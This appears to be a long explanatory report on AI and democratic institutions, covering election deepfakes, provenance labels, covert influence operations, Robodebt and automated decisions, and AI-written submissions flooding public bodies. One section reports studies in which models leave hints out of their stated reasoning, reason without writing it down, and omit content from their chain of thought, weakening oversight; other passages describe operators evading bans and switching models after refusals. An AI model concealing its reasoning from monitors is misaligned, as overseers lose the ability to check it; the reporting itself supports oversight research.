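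The researchers repeated the image tests in October. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, report real improvement at only one of the six companies, OpenAI. ChatGPT now answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons, and its slower version refused to make the memo. Meta AI got worse, producing a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though it garbled some of the text. Google's Gemini made more realistic images and no longer put a visible watermark on them. The images still carried an invisible watermark, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026).

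A week later, a different test of OpenAI's tools had a much worse result. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reports that the company's new image generator produced images conveying false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. Most of the Brennan prompts were about fraud and voting procedure, while NewsGuard's were about candidates, so OpenAI may have fixed the problem for one kind of fake but not the other. The two groups may also have tested different versions of the generator.

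Gaps of this kind are common. When the Tow Center, a journalism research centre, asked six generators to show 15 public figures at a protest, it found inconsistent restrictions, the Columbia Journalism Review reported. In 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories* had found that four popular tools produced election disinformation in 41% of cases. These studies used prompts that differ too much to show a trend, but the gaps remain after two years of public attention.

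Ahmed argues that modest changes would prevent much of this misuse, such as listing election disinformation as a disallowed use and applying the same rules to every version of a product. OpenAI's progress supports this. But companies are under less pressure than they were before the 2024 elections, when the main AI firms signed an accord at the Munich Security Conference promising to limit deceptive election content. Norden told Hendrix that the accord's website seems to have disappeared and that nobody has recently reported on whether the companies kept their promises.

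### Why chatbots vouch for fakes

The Brennan researchers also showed the fakes to chatbots and asked whether they were authentic. Most chatbots answered incorrectly, even about images they had generated. Some credited the fakes to real photographers or linked them to real events.

A chatbot usually judges whether a picture is real by what it depicts and whether it looks plausible, and a good fake looks plausible. The model also has no memory of the images it made for other users. Unless the developer connects it to a tool that reads provenance data, it can only guess whether an image is fake, and its training tends to make the guess sound confident.

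Chatbots also mistake real images for fakes. In June 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted a real photograph of National Guard members sleeping on a floor in Los Angeles. ChatGPT told people who asked that it was fake, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2025), and some accused Newsom of deception. The digital forensics expert Hany Farid warned in the same report that fakes make it easier for people to dismiss genuine evidence against them as manufactured. If a developer cannot make its chatbot judge images reliably, it could at least make the chatbot decline to judge them.

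Companies dispute how well such tests reflect ordinary use. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found chatbots spreading false information about AI-generated images. Google replied that the test had used outdated models through a developer channel, and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims. The Newsom case, however, involved ordinary users.

### What a label can prove

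Provenance data can be a signed label inside the image file. Under C2PA, a standard that many companies share, the image generator computes a short digital fingerprint of the picture, adds a statement of which tool made it, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check that nobody has altered either one. But a website may strip the label during upload, and a screenshot of the picture won't include it.

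To add an invisible watermark, the generator slightly changes many pixels in a pattern too faint for people to see. A detector then checks whether the pattern appears more strongly than chance would explain. The watermark can survive cropping and compression that would destroy a label, although heavy editing may make it too weak to detect reliably. Often only the company that added the watermark can read it.

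Finding either mark is strong evidence that AI made the picture, but the absence of both is much weaker evidence that the picture is real. Provenance data works best when people aren't trying to hide their use of AI, because those who are can avoid or remove the marks. Suppose AI made 20% of the suspicious pictures that a newsroom receives. If 90% of those AI pictures carry a readable mark, an unmarked picture has only a 2.4% chance of being AI-made. If deceivers avoid or remove marks so that only 30% carry one, the chance is 15%, not far below the original 20%.

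California's AI Transparency Act, in force since 2 August 2026, requires developers of widely used AI systems to put provenance data in the images, video and audio their tools generate, and to offer the public a free detection tool. It does not cover text. It also does not require one company's detector to read another's provenance data, as Norden pointed out to Hendrix. A voter with a suspicious picture may have to try several companies' detectors, and even if none of them finds anything, the picture could still come from an AI tool that adds no provenance data.

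The first results under the act are poor. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* that most chatbots still did not look for the labels. Norden said Gemini was the only chatbot tested after 2 August that used the metadata. Its performance improved, and it became more careful, telling users what the metadata showed and advising them to check other sources. Developers could fairly easily make other chatbots check for the labels, because the data is already in many of the files.

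Labels also depend on platforms to reach people who never ask a chatbot. Meta says it uses C2PA and other industry signals to label AI-made posts, and a later amendment to California's act is due to require large platforms, starting in 2027, to show users the provenance data. But a label shows only how a picture was made, so these checks would not catch a real photograph with a false caption.

### How developers find covert campaigns

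Refusal training does little to stop covert propaganda, because each request can look innocent. A propagandist might ask for an article on the war in Iran or a short author's biography, but so might a freelance journalist. According to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI therefore looks for patterns of behaviour across an account instead of judging single requests.

Investigators might notice several accounts writing biographies for people who supposedly live in different countries, or one account drafting the same political comment in many voices. They can search the web for the resulting text, find the profiles that posted it, and look for connected accounts. Some operators also use the chatbot for internal tasks, which makes their operations easier to trace. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that asked ChatGPT for code to automate social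 media logins and had it polish internal work reports, which revealed how they tried to avoid detection.

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had shut down an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven supposedly Western journalists. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that almost 100 articles appeared under their names in roughly a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. One, "Ervin B. Hoskins", had accounts on X and Instagram. Instagram's transparency information placed his account in Iran, so the evidence came from social media platforms as well as from ChatGPT.

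The articles OpenAI found date from July 2025 to October 2026. Even if the company spent part of that time watching the operation before acting, the invented reporters were able to publish for about 15 months. The outlets' editors could have stopped them sooner by video-calling them or checking their references.

OpenAI also banned accounts connected to a Russian operation that ran a front organisation in Latin America, the Social Research Center, to undermine support for Ukraine. Its local employees, who apparently did not know whom they were working for, wrote most of the original content. The Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Banning the accounts exposed the operation but did little to reduce its capacity to produce propaganda.

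Other developers have reported similar cases. In 2025 Anthropic described a commercial service that used Claude to run more than 100 social media personas for several clients, and to decide when each persona should comment, share or like a post. Google reported the same year that about three quarters of the Gemini use it had traced to influence operations came from Iranian groups. These reports are valuable because only the companies can see the accounts, but this also means outsiders cannot tell how many operations the companies miss. Each company also chooses which cases to publish.

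Banned operators often come back. OpenAI restricts access from Russia, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Fortune* that the users behind a Russian campaign got around this by disguising their location. They were promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described community of experts, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes how a different Russian group, which the company had exposed in 2024, returned the next year and used other firms' tools to make videos.

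### From fake reporters to AI swarms

The operations caught so far still needed people to manage them. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* that this will change. They use "swarm" to mean a large group of AI agents that need little human supervision, keep stable identities and memories, work towards a shared goal, and adjust to how people respond.

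Older networks of automated accounts were relatively easy to spot because they posted the same text at the same time. In a swarm, each account could have its own style, interests and history. Agents could join a local parents' group months before an election, talk mostly about schools, and mention a candidate only later. They could also test many versions of a message and spread the ones that worked.

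In this argument, the main danger is false consensus. People partly judge what is normal or true by what those around them seem to believe, so a hundred accounts that agree may influence someone even if a single article would not. A swarm could also fill the web with text that later AI models learn from.

The mechanism is plausible, and the service Anthropic found, in which a model directed over 100 personas, is an early and much cruder example. But the paper is mostly a forecast, and even a convincing account has to get real people's attention. A swarm running on a commercial model would also give its developer a lot of activity to detect. If it ran on an open-weight model, only the platforms could look for it, by finding accounts that coordinate too well. Platforms are poorly prepared to show that they do this. According to EconoTimes, ISD reviewed six platforms and found that they disclose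 little about how their AI features work or how they test them, and give researchers little or no access.

### The arithmetic of switching

How much misuse do refusals and bans actually prevent? Let c be the share of attempts that people make on guarded models, b the share of those attempts that the guards block, and s the share of blocked users who succeed elsewhere, which is the effect of switching. The share of all misuse prevented is then

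M = c · b · (1 − s)

Suppose 70% of attempts use guarded models, the guards block 80% of those, and 90% of blocked users succeed with another tool. Then M = 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.056, or about 6%. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured s for election fakes.

Better filters alone would change little. If they blocked every attempt, M would rise only to 7%. If the filters stayed the same but half of the blocked users gave up, M would rise to 28%. A developer that reports a higher refusal rate has improved b, the share of attempts blocked, but the benefit depends mostly on s, the share of blocked users who give up, and a single company has little control over that.

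All the evidence on switching between models comes from individual cases, and it suggests that professional operators switch readily. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they may use different models at different stages of their work. In one case, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports, ChatGPT refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same user also had ChatGPT edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations, so the refusal evidently didn't end the work.

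Open-weight models push s towards 1, because people can run them without filters or the risk of a ban, and the developer cannot recall copies already downloaded. Users do not need the best model available, because faking a memo or a blurry photograph of a ballot box is no longer difficult. If every company with a hosted model adopted strict safeguards, s would fall for people who only know how to use an app, but would barely change for a government agency with its own programmers.

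Safeguards can therefore affect users very differently, which a single average would not show. Suppose someone is annoyed about an election and wants a fake picture to share that evening. If c is 0.9, b is 0.8 and s is 0.4, safeguards prevent 43% of such attempts. For a professional operation with c at 0.7, b at 0.5 and s at 0.98, they prevent less than 1%. Safeguards are well worth having against casual fakes, but they do almost nothing to stop professional ones unless they also slow the operation down.

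Delay can matter a great deal just before a vote. A fake recording meant for the last weekend of a campaign is worthless if the maker needs another week to find a suitable tool. Extra cost can also discourage an operation that needs thousands of items, or one that works for clients and must make a profit. The formula also leaves out the warning that takedown reports give to others. The Hoskins accounts on X and Instagram appeared to be suspended by the time OpenAI published its findings, and after that editors could look for the seven names.

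### One dollar to make, weeks to trace

Before New Hampshire's primary in January 2024, voters received phone calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them to "save your vote" for the general election. A political operative later admitted to commissioning the calls. According to the Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024), the audio reportedly cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes to make.

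Checking the calls took far longer than making them. They went out two days before the vote, and the state's attorney general warned voters the next day. Investigators needed about two more weeks to name the companies behind the calls, and the operative came forward roughly a month after the primary. The maker of a fake only has to produce something plausible, while a checker has to find out where it came from, establish what happened, and get the correction to the people who heard the original. AI makes fakes much cheaper to produce but helps less with checking them, which often depends on phone records and witnesses.

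The penalties came from outside the AI industry. The Federal Communications Commission fined the operative $6 million, and a phone company that had transmitted the calls agreed to pay $1 million. A New Hampshire jury acquitted the operative of criminal charges in 2025. The commission can enforce its rules on phone companies whichever tool made the voice, so switching to another model does not help the caller.

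Fact-checkers need to investigate each false claim only once if platforms then find the copies. EconoTimes reports that NewsGuard had counted 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the 2026 midterms by 26 October, an average of more than 13 per claim. But many platforms have been moving away from this approach. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States and rely on notes written by users.

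After a 2024 citizens' assembly, Taiwan passed a law requiring advertising platforms to verify who is paying for an advertisement and disclose when it uses a deepfake. Platforms can be liable for losses if they leave a fraudulent advertisement up. An advertiser who switches to an open-weight model still has to pass the same platform's checks. This probably explains why the reported fall in impersonation advertisements, 94% within a year, is much larger than any effect developers have shown for their own safeguards.

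Taiwan's success would be hard to repeat for election fakes in general. The evidence for it is a before-and-after comparison, which leaves some doubt about the cause. Many of the advertisements were also investment scams, which almost nobody defends. Platforms have a contract with each advertiser and can inspect an advertisement before it runs, but ordinary posts have no paying customer behind them. If a government made platforms check every political post in advance, it would have a powerful tool for censorship.

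### Have fakes changed an election?

The evidence suggests that AI fakes mostly did not disrupt the 2024 elections, although many people had expected them to. The Atlantic Council (2024) reported that October that few deepfakes had had the feared impact, and that people treated most of them more like memes than evidence. Covert influence campaigns that used AI were also small. OpenAI's first report on such campaigns, in May 2024, covered five operations, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of impact, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. One, run by an Israeli marketing company, had only about 2,000 followers across its Instagram accounts.

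Simon and Altay (2025) set out the sceptical case most fully in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a review for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that a lack of supply never limited misinformation. People have little attention to spare, most get their news from familiar sources, and the minority who seek out false stories could already find plenty. Better-looking fakes add little, because a real photograph with a misleading caption works well enough. Voters' choices also depend mainly on party loyalty and on how they think the country is doing, and a single fake can hardly alter either.

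This argument explains well why 2024 was quiet, but it is a weaker guide to future elections. It applies better to fakes that compete openly for attention than to false stories that appear in sources people already trust. According to NPR, OpenAI found that the 2026 campaigns that placed stories in established outlets seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts. The operators also claimed in internal reports to have drawn a response from a member of the European Parliament, though they had reason to exaggerate to impress their bosses.

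Precautions may also have helped. PolitiFact's review of why 2024 did not become "the AI election" lists OpenAI's ban on political campaigning and its block on images of real people, Meta's disclosure rules for advertisements, and TikTok's automatic labels. A researcher it interviewed thought that attention from officials, advocates and the public had mattered. No one can test this properly, since there was no comparable election without the precautions.

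For the 2026 midterms, published counts show that false claims circulated widely, but NewsGuard's figures combine AI fakes with other falsehoods and do not measure how many voters believed them. Of the claims' confirmed appearances, 57% were on X, and 24 were segments on national cable news, which reaches an audience without AI. OpenAI said that a China-linked campaign against American data centres, which it exposed in June, showed no sign of "meaningful breakout beyond its own activity". None of this evidence shows that a fake changed the result of a race. To rule out a small effect in a very close race, researchers would need to know who saw the fake and how those people would otherwise have voted.

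An influence campaign can damage an election even if nobody proves that it changed votes. In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election after intelligence services described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the candidate who had come first. The court mentioned the opaque use of digital technology and AI, but the case centred on covert promotion and undeclared campaign money. Safeguards on image generators would have done little to prevent either. TikTok could have looked for the coordinated accounts, and election authorities could have looked for the undeclared money.

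## Who can make AI-assisted government decisions open to challenge?

When Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the presidential vote, it published its reasons, so lawyers, politicians and voters could argue about whether those reasons were good enough. People need reasons for smaller decisions too. Suppose a city refuses a woman public housing because its records wrongly list her as the owner of her sister's house. If the city gives her that reason, she can send in the deeds. If it tells her only that she is ineligible, she cannot know that it has made a mistake, and a judge has nothing to check against the law.

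Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that people can contest a government decision only if they have a lasting record of what information the agency relied on, which rule it applied, and why it thought the rule fitted the facts. AI can make such a record harder to obtain in three ways, and different people can act on each. Developers and researchers can try to make a model's stated reasons match the ones that produced its answer. The agency decides how many cases to automate and how many to check, and legislators and courts decide what a supplier may keep secret.

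### Are a model's stated reasons its real ones?

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning is "faithful" if it describes what actually led to the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for faithfulness. Each written step must matter, so that reversing it could change the answer. The answer must depend on those steps, so a model fails this condition if it decides first and finds reasons afterwards, as an official might. The steps must include every important cause of the answer. They should also follow the relevant standards, such as logic or the law, though this condition is looser because a model can report bad reasoning faithfully.

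A common test of whether a model's written reasoning is faithful is to add a hint suggesting an answer to a question and see whether the model adopts that answer without mentioning the hint. In one study that Barez and colleagues cite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and tests of this kind can overstate the problem. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study that found reasoning models much more faithful than ordinary ones, though only on one narrow kind of hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right.

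But models need to write out their reasoning less and less. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, which reports that many properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without writing down any working that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for models the institute had tested earlier.

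Newer models were also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result does not show how often models leave out their real reasons in ordinary use. Still, it weakens the reassurance in OpenAI's March paper *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, which treated models' poor control over their written reasoning as a safeguard.

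Most decisions about food aid are easier than a 40-minute competition problem. A model can probably make most of them without written reasoning, so the explanation given with a decision may sound plausible without reflecting how the model reached it.

Developers' choices affect how informative a model's written reasoning is, but not always helpfully. OpenAI's researchers found that models that predict text better, and models with certain designs, can do more reasoning without writing it down (Pachocki, 2026, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*). Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can give a model more control over what it writes. Much of what makes models more capable therefore seems to make their written reasoning less informative. An agency can't fix that, but it can avoid treating the reasoning as proof of how the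 model reached its answer.

### Changing the facts instead of reading the reasons

A counterfactual test is another way to check an explanation. As *Position* (2026) describes it, the tester changes the facts cited as decisive and sees whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. If a model recommends refusing a grant because the applicant's savings are too high, the tester lowers the savings and asks again. The tester can also change something the explanation left out, such as the applicant's postcode, and if the answer changes, the explanation was incomplete. Auditors can run this test without seeing inside the model, and developers can use it in training to make reasoning more faithful.

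The test needs care when an agency has several grounds for refusal. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) had 20 models explain refusals under seven sets of rules, including those for American food aid, public housing and student aid. In one case, a family had assets above the limit for public housing and also owned a suitable home. Either fact was enough to exclude them, but Google's Gemma-4-12B mentioned only the assets. The explanation was true, but a family that reduced its assets and reapplied would be refused again because it still owned the home.

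Let R₁, …, Rₖ be the separate sets of facts that are each enough for a refusal, and let C be the facts in the explanation that the applicant could change. Changing them can reverse the decision only if

C ∩ Rᵢ ≠ ∅ for every i

so the explanation has to include at least one fact from every ground. For the housing family, C contains the assets but not the home. A simple counterfactual test would go wrong here as well, because lowering the assets would leave the refusal in place and make a true reason look false.

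Of the explanations that fully stated at least one true ground, 37% would still have led to another refusal. The most advanced models did much better. Their explanations could lead to a different outcome in 92 to 99% of refusals with several grounds. Asking weaker models for every applicable rule also helped. Arunkumar V recommends building explanations from the rules themselves, which an agency can do whichever model it buys. This works for an asset limit but not for a judgment such as whether someone is too ill to work. It also wouldn't be enough for the woman whose sister owns the house, because she needs a way to show that the city has its facts wrong, not advice on how to qualify.

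### How Robodebt turned averages into debts

The damage from Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, came from arithmetic. A royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, reported on the scheme in 2023. By law, many benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, which recipients reported as they went along. The government compared these reports with annual income figures from the tax office.

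Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost the job, and claimed benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. The system flagged a mismatch and requested an explanation. If the person did not reply or could not find the old payslips, it divided the annual total by 26 and counted A$1,000 as income for each fortnight. The person then appeared to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits, and the government demanded money back.

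Before Robodebt, staff investigated mismatches, often by asking employers for records. Robodebt left that work to recipients, some of whom had to account for wages from years earlier. Cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging people's income was not consistent with the law. In 2017 a tribunal member ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, but it kept averaging other people's income. Because the tribunal did not publish those rulings, most recipients never heard of them. The government conceded in court in November 2019 that one such debt was unlawful. In 2020 it promised to repay A$721 million on about 470,000 debts.

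### Which remedy would have stopped it?

More faithful AI reasoning would have made no difference, because the scheme used no AI reasoning. A counterfactual test would have exposed the flaw in an afternoon. Moving the A$26,000 from the first half of the year to the second completely changes the benefit owed under the law, but leaves the averaged income the same. However, the government kept the scheme going even though its own lawyers had already found the problem.

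Good records would have helped the recipients more. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues propose that agencies log the inputs, sources, software version and level of uncertainty behind each decision, in a form that lets auditors search across cases. If every debt notice had stated that the income figure was an average, recipients and their advisers could have seen much sooner that thousands of people could make the same argument.

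The volume of cases was less of an obstacle than it seems. Nobody could have re-examined every debt, but a small sample is enough to reveal a widespread fault. If a share q of decisions contains an error, the chance that a random sample of n decisions includes at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 5% of decisions are wrong, a sample of 100 has a 99.4% chance of including at least one wrong decision. If one decision in 10,000 is wrong, the chance is only 1%, so people with unusual circumstances still need a way to appeal. Software could check more cases, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that a person eventually has to understand and trust that software too.

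The remedy most likely to have ended Robodebt early is a legal rule that an agency that loses on a point of law must either appeal or apply the ruling to everyone in the same position. In 2017, this rule would have forced the department to defend income averaging in public or give it up. Only legislators or courts can impose such a rule.

### When human sign-off works

Many proposals rely on a person to approve each decision, and there is some evidence that this can work. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied an American child-welfare hotline where a technical fault had caused a tool to show staff some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Staff had other information about the family as well as the score.

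Green (2022) is more pessimistic. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the checking the policies expect of them. Green also warns that a human signature can make a faulty tool look legitimate. The hotline result suggests that reviewers are more useful when they have their own information and the authority to disagree. The agency controls both. A Robodebt official who had to obtain payslips before approving a debt would have stopped many false debts that an official who saw only the averaged figure would have approved.

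Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues propose that safeguards depend on what the AI is used for. If a court switched from using AI for internal research memos to using it for bail or sentencing recommendations, it would have to tell the people affected, keep the model's full reasoning, require human approval, and provide a way to appeal. The stored reasoning is the least valuable of these safeguards, given recent evidence that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

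### What suppliers may keep secret

An agency may be unable to explain a decision because its supplier will not reveal how the system works. *Trustworthy AI and Democracy* (Mentxaka, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) notes that systems can be opaque for strategic as well as technical reasons, and that opacity can shield decisions from scrutiny.

Courts have differed on how much people may learn about automated assessments used in decisions about them. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a company's secret risk score at sentencing, provided that the report carried warnings and the score did not decide the sentence. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian case in which a mobile phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. It held that the person was entitled to an explanation of how the system had actually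 used their data. Under that ruling, a company that claims a trade secret must show the material to a court or regulator, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

Agencies can act before anyone sues by refusing to buy a system unless the contract gives auditors access and requires the supplier to keep logs, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend. A large ministry has the bargaining power to insist on this, but a small town may not.

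### British records and European deadlines

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard calls for public bodies to publish a record of each algorithmic tool, covering what it does, who supplied it, what data it uses and how staff oversee it. The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in 2024, through policy rather than statute. That November, *The Guardian* reported that no department had registered a tool since the standard became mandatory, though a batch of records followed in December. Because each record describes a tool rather than an individual decision, an applicant could learn from it that software had played a part in a refusal, but not why the agency refused them.

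The EU's AI Act sets stricter duties, but the EU has delayed them. The Act classes certain uses as high-risk, including decisions on whether people qualify for public benefits, and requires risk management, data governance and human oversight for them. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 without changing their content. Other high-risk duties will follow in August 2028. Raposo, who thinks the Act regulates too much, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and argues that the EU has only gained time.

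Even once fully in force, the Act would probably not cover a scheme like Robodebt, because its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The data-protection law behind the Austrian ruling suits such schemes better because it covers fully automated decisions with serious effects, whether or not they involve AI. Legislators who want to prevent another Robodebt should regulate such decisions regardless of the technology used to make them.

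### Are human officials any easier to question?

A caseworker can also refuse someone on a hunch and write down a respectable reason afterwards. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept this but argue that institutions have centuries of practice in testing human explanations. A court can have an official cross-examined under oath, and an official who lies risks punishment.

However, testers can run the same case through software a thousand times, changing only the applicant's name, which they can't do with a caseworker. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) argues that, with the right rules, algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect than it is in human decisions.

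Rerunning a case through a language model to check a decision works only if the agency has saved the exact inputs, instructions and model version. The agency also has to run each case several times, because the answers can vary by chance. The developer has to keep that model version available, but companies regularly retire old models, and legal challenges can take years. More than two years passed between the first tribunal rulings against Australia's Robodebt scheme and the government's concession in court. Developers could promise to keep retired models available to courts and auditors for as long as people can appeal the decisions. An agency that runs an open-weight model can keep its own copy.

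## Who can keep AI-written submissions from overwhelming public institutions?

A right to appeal protects people only if an official has time to read the appeal. Public bodies have always had far fewer staff to read submissions than people who might send them, but the effort of writing kept the number of submissions manageable. To object to a building plan or request government records, someone had to find the right office, learn the rules and write a letter, and most people who were only mildly annoyed did not go to that trouble.

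Determined groups could upset this balance without AI. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recall that after the 2020 American election, activists sent local offices so many records requests that Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff from election work to finding documents. That took organisation, but according to a writer for Computer Weekly, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks largely by itself) can now research and file a council tax appeal for about 12p.

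Even honest submissions can overwhelm public institutions. If an appeal costs 12p, everyone who might be paying too much has a good reason to file one, and each appeal lengthens the wait for the others. Requiring effort was never a reliable way to filter submissions. Loosemore (2026) argues in *The end to governing in prose* that public services implicitly treat effort as a sign of sincerity and need, and that this assumption is often false. Someone in serious difficulty may be least able to fill in a long form.

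### A queue of 20,000 comments

Suppose an agency can read 200 comments a day and normally receives 150. One morning an extra 20,000 arrive. Staff can spare time for only 50 of them a day, so they need 400 days to clear the backlog. In general,

T = B / (c − a)

where T is the number of days, B the backlog, c the number of comments staff can read in a day and a the number that normally arrive. The figures are invented, but they show which changes matter most.

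| What changes | Days to clear the backlog |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 400 |
| Developers stop half of the extra comments | 200 |
| An identity check removes 95% of them | 20 |
| The same check, but real people sent all of them | 400 |
| Comments become short enough for staff to read 400 a day | 80 |
| Comments take a third longer to read | Never |

If comments take a third longer to read, staff get through only 150 a day, which is just enough to keep up with normal arrivals, so the backlog doesn't shrink. If arrivals rose permanently to 190 a day, the backlog would take 2,000 days to clear, and above 200 a day it would keep growing. A small permanent increase in the number or length of comments can therefore do more damage than a single large flood.

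The identity check looks like the best remedy only because the example assumes that 95% of the extra comments came from people who could not pass it.

### What public bodies have received

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) is the broadest survey, covering 2,288 services in 12 countries. It counts a surge only if officials or a reputable outside source blamed AI for it, which leaves 84 cases. Submissions had become longer or more complex in 90% of them and more numerous in 60%. In 87%, people had used a chatbot to write the text and then submitted it by hand. The survey found no sign yet of agents using government websites on their own.

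Courts appear to be among the more seriously affected institutions. Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, received 55% more cases in 2025 than the year before and largely blamed AI. Some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. In American federal courts, the share of cases brought by people without lawyers and the average length of those cases have risen sharply since 2022.

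According to 凤凰网, local government lawyers in Britain told *The Guardian* that most complaints had grown to ten times their former length, with the longest at about 200 pages. EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Correspondence Adds to UK Public Bodies' Workload* (2026) cites an estimate that about half the emails to one Labour MP's office now involve AI. Schmitz and colleagues also list local plan consultations, in which councils ask residents where new building should go, among the processes receiving more and longer responses. In November 2025 *The Guardian* described a service called Objector that charged £45 to look for grounds to refuse a planning application and write the objection.

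Records requests have risen less sharply, at least in London. Transport for London received 4,769 in 2025–26, only 5% above the previous peak.

It is hard to say how much of this AI caused. Schmitz and colleagues make no causal claim. Only 25 of their cases have figures over time, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT existed. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *News from the Ombudsman* reports 27,625 complaints about English local services in 2025–26, up 33% in a year. In *What are people complaining about?*, the ombudsman links the rise to failing services and a loss of public confidence. Complaints about benefits and tax grew by 65%. Bad treatment gives people more reason to complain, and AI probably leads more of them to do so.

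### False names in Southern California

In the best-known American case, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District voted 7–5 in June 2025 against rules that would have put fees on new gas heaters. Items before the board usually attract a handful of comments, but this one attracted more than 20,000 opposing emails through CiviClick, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. CiviClick advertised itself as an AI-powered advocacy platform, but the emails may not have contained any AI-written text.

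Staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders, and five replied. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that two of them had sent a message and three knew nothing about the messages sent in their names. CiviClick's chief executive has since denied using AI in this campaign and says the firm contacted more than half a million people to get the messages. A Sierra Club adviser who supported the rules doubts the denial.

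Three people out of five are enough to suggest that somebody used names without permission, but far too few to estimate how often this happened. The board also faced pressure besides the emails. Almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to go to court to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances.

Other officials have had the same problem. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) cites at least ten emails sent to Bay Area air regulators without the named sender's consent. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to messages about a gas pipeline and learned that the constituents named on them had never written. New Mexico's environment department changed its comment portal after reports of fraudulent comments supporting a data centre, according to KSFR's *New Mexico environment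 department updates public comment portal following fraud reports* (2026).

AI can make forged messages harder to spot by making them less alike, but people have submitted millions of them without AI. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal about internet regulation were fake.

Sometimes people can inflate a comment count without forging any comments. Until September 2026, the federal comment website, regulations.gov, let anyone who attached a file state how many people the file represented, up to 999,999, and added that number to the public total. Marcum and Haddad tested this, and one proposal's total jumped from 310 to over a million by the next day (*GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, 2026). Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed rule about federal grants, but the real number was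 about 164,000. The agency that runs the site fixed the problem by removing the question from the form.

A resident who asks a chatbot to draft an objection, reads it and sends it under her own name has not forged anything. Agencies can check whether people consented to letters sent in their names, and prosecutors can punish forgery. But to handle honest letters, agencies need more capacity to read them.

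### Can officials recognise AI-written text?

In 2019 Max Weiss, then a Harvard student, used a language model to write 1,001 comments on Idaho's proposed changes to Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. Weiss submitted them to the federal website, where they made up more than half of the 1,810 comments received, and later withdrew them. People asked to tell the AI comments from human ones did no better than chance.

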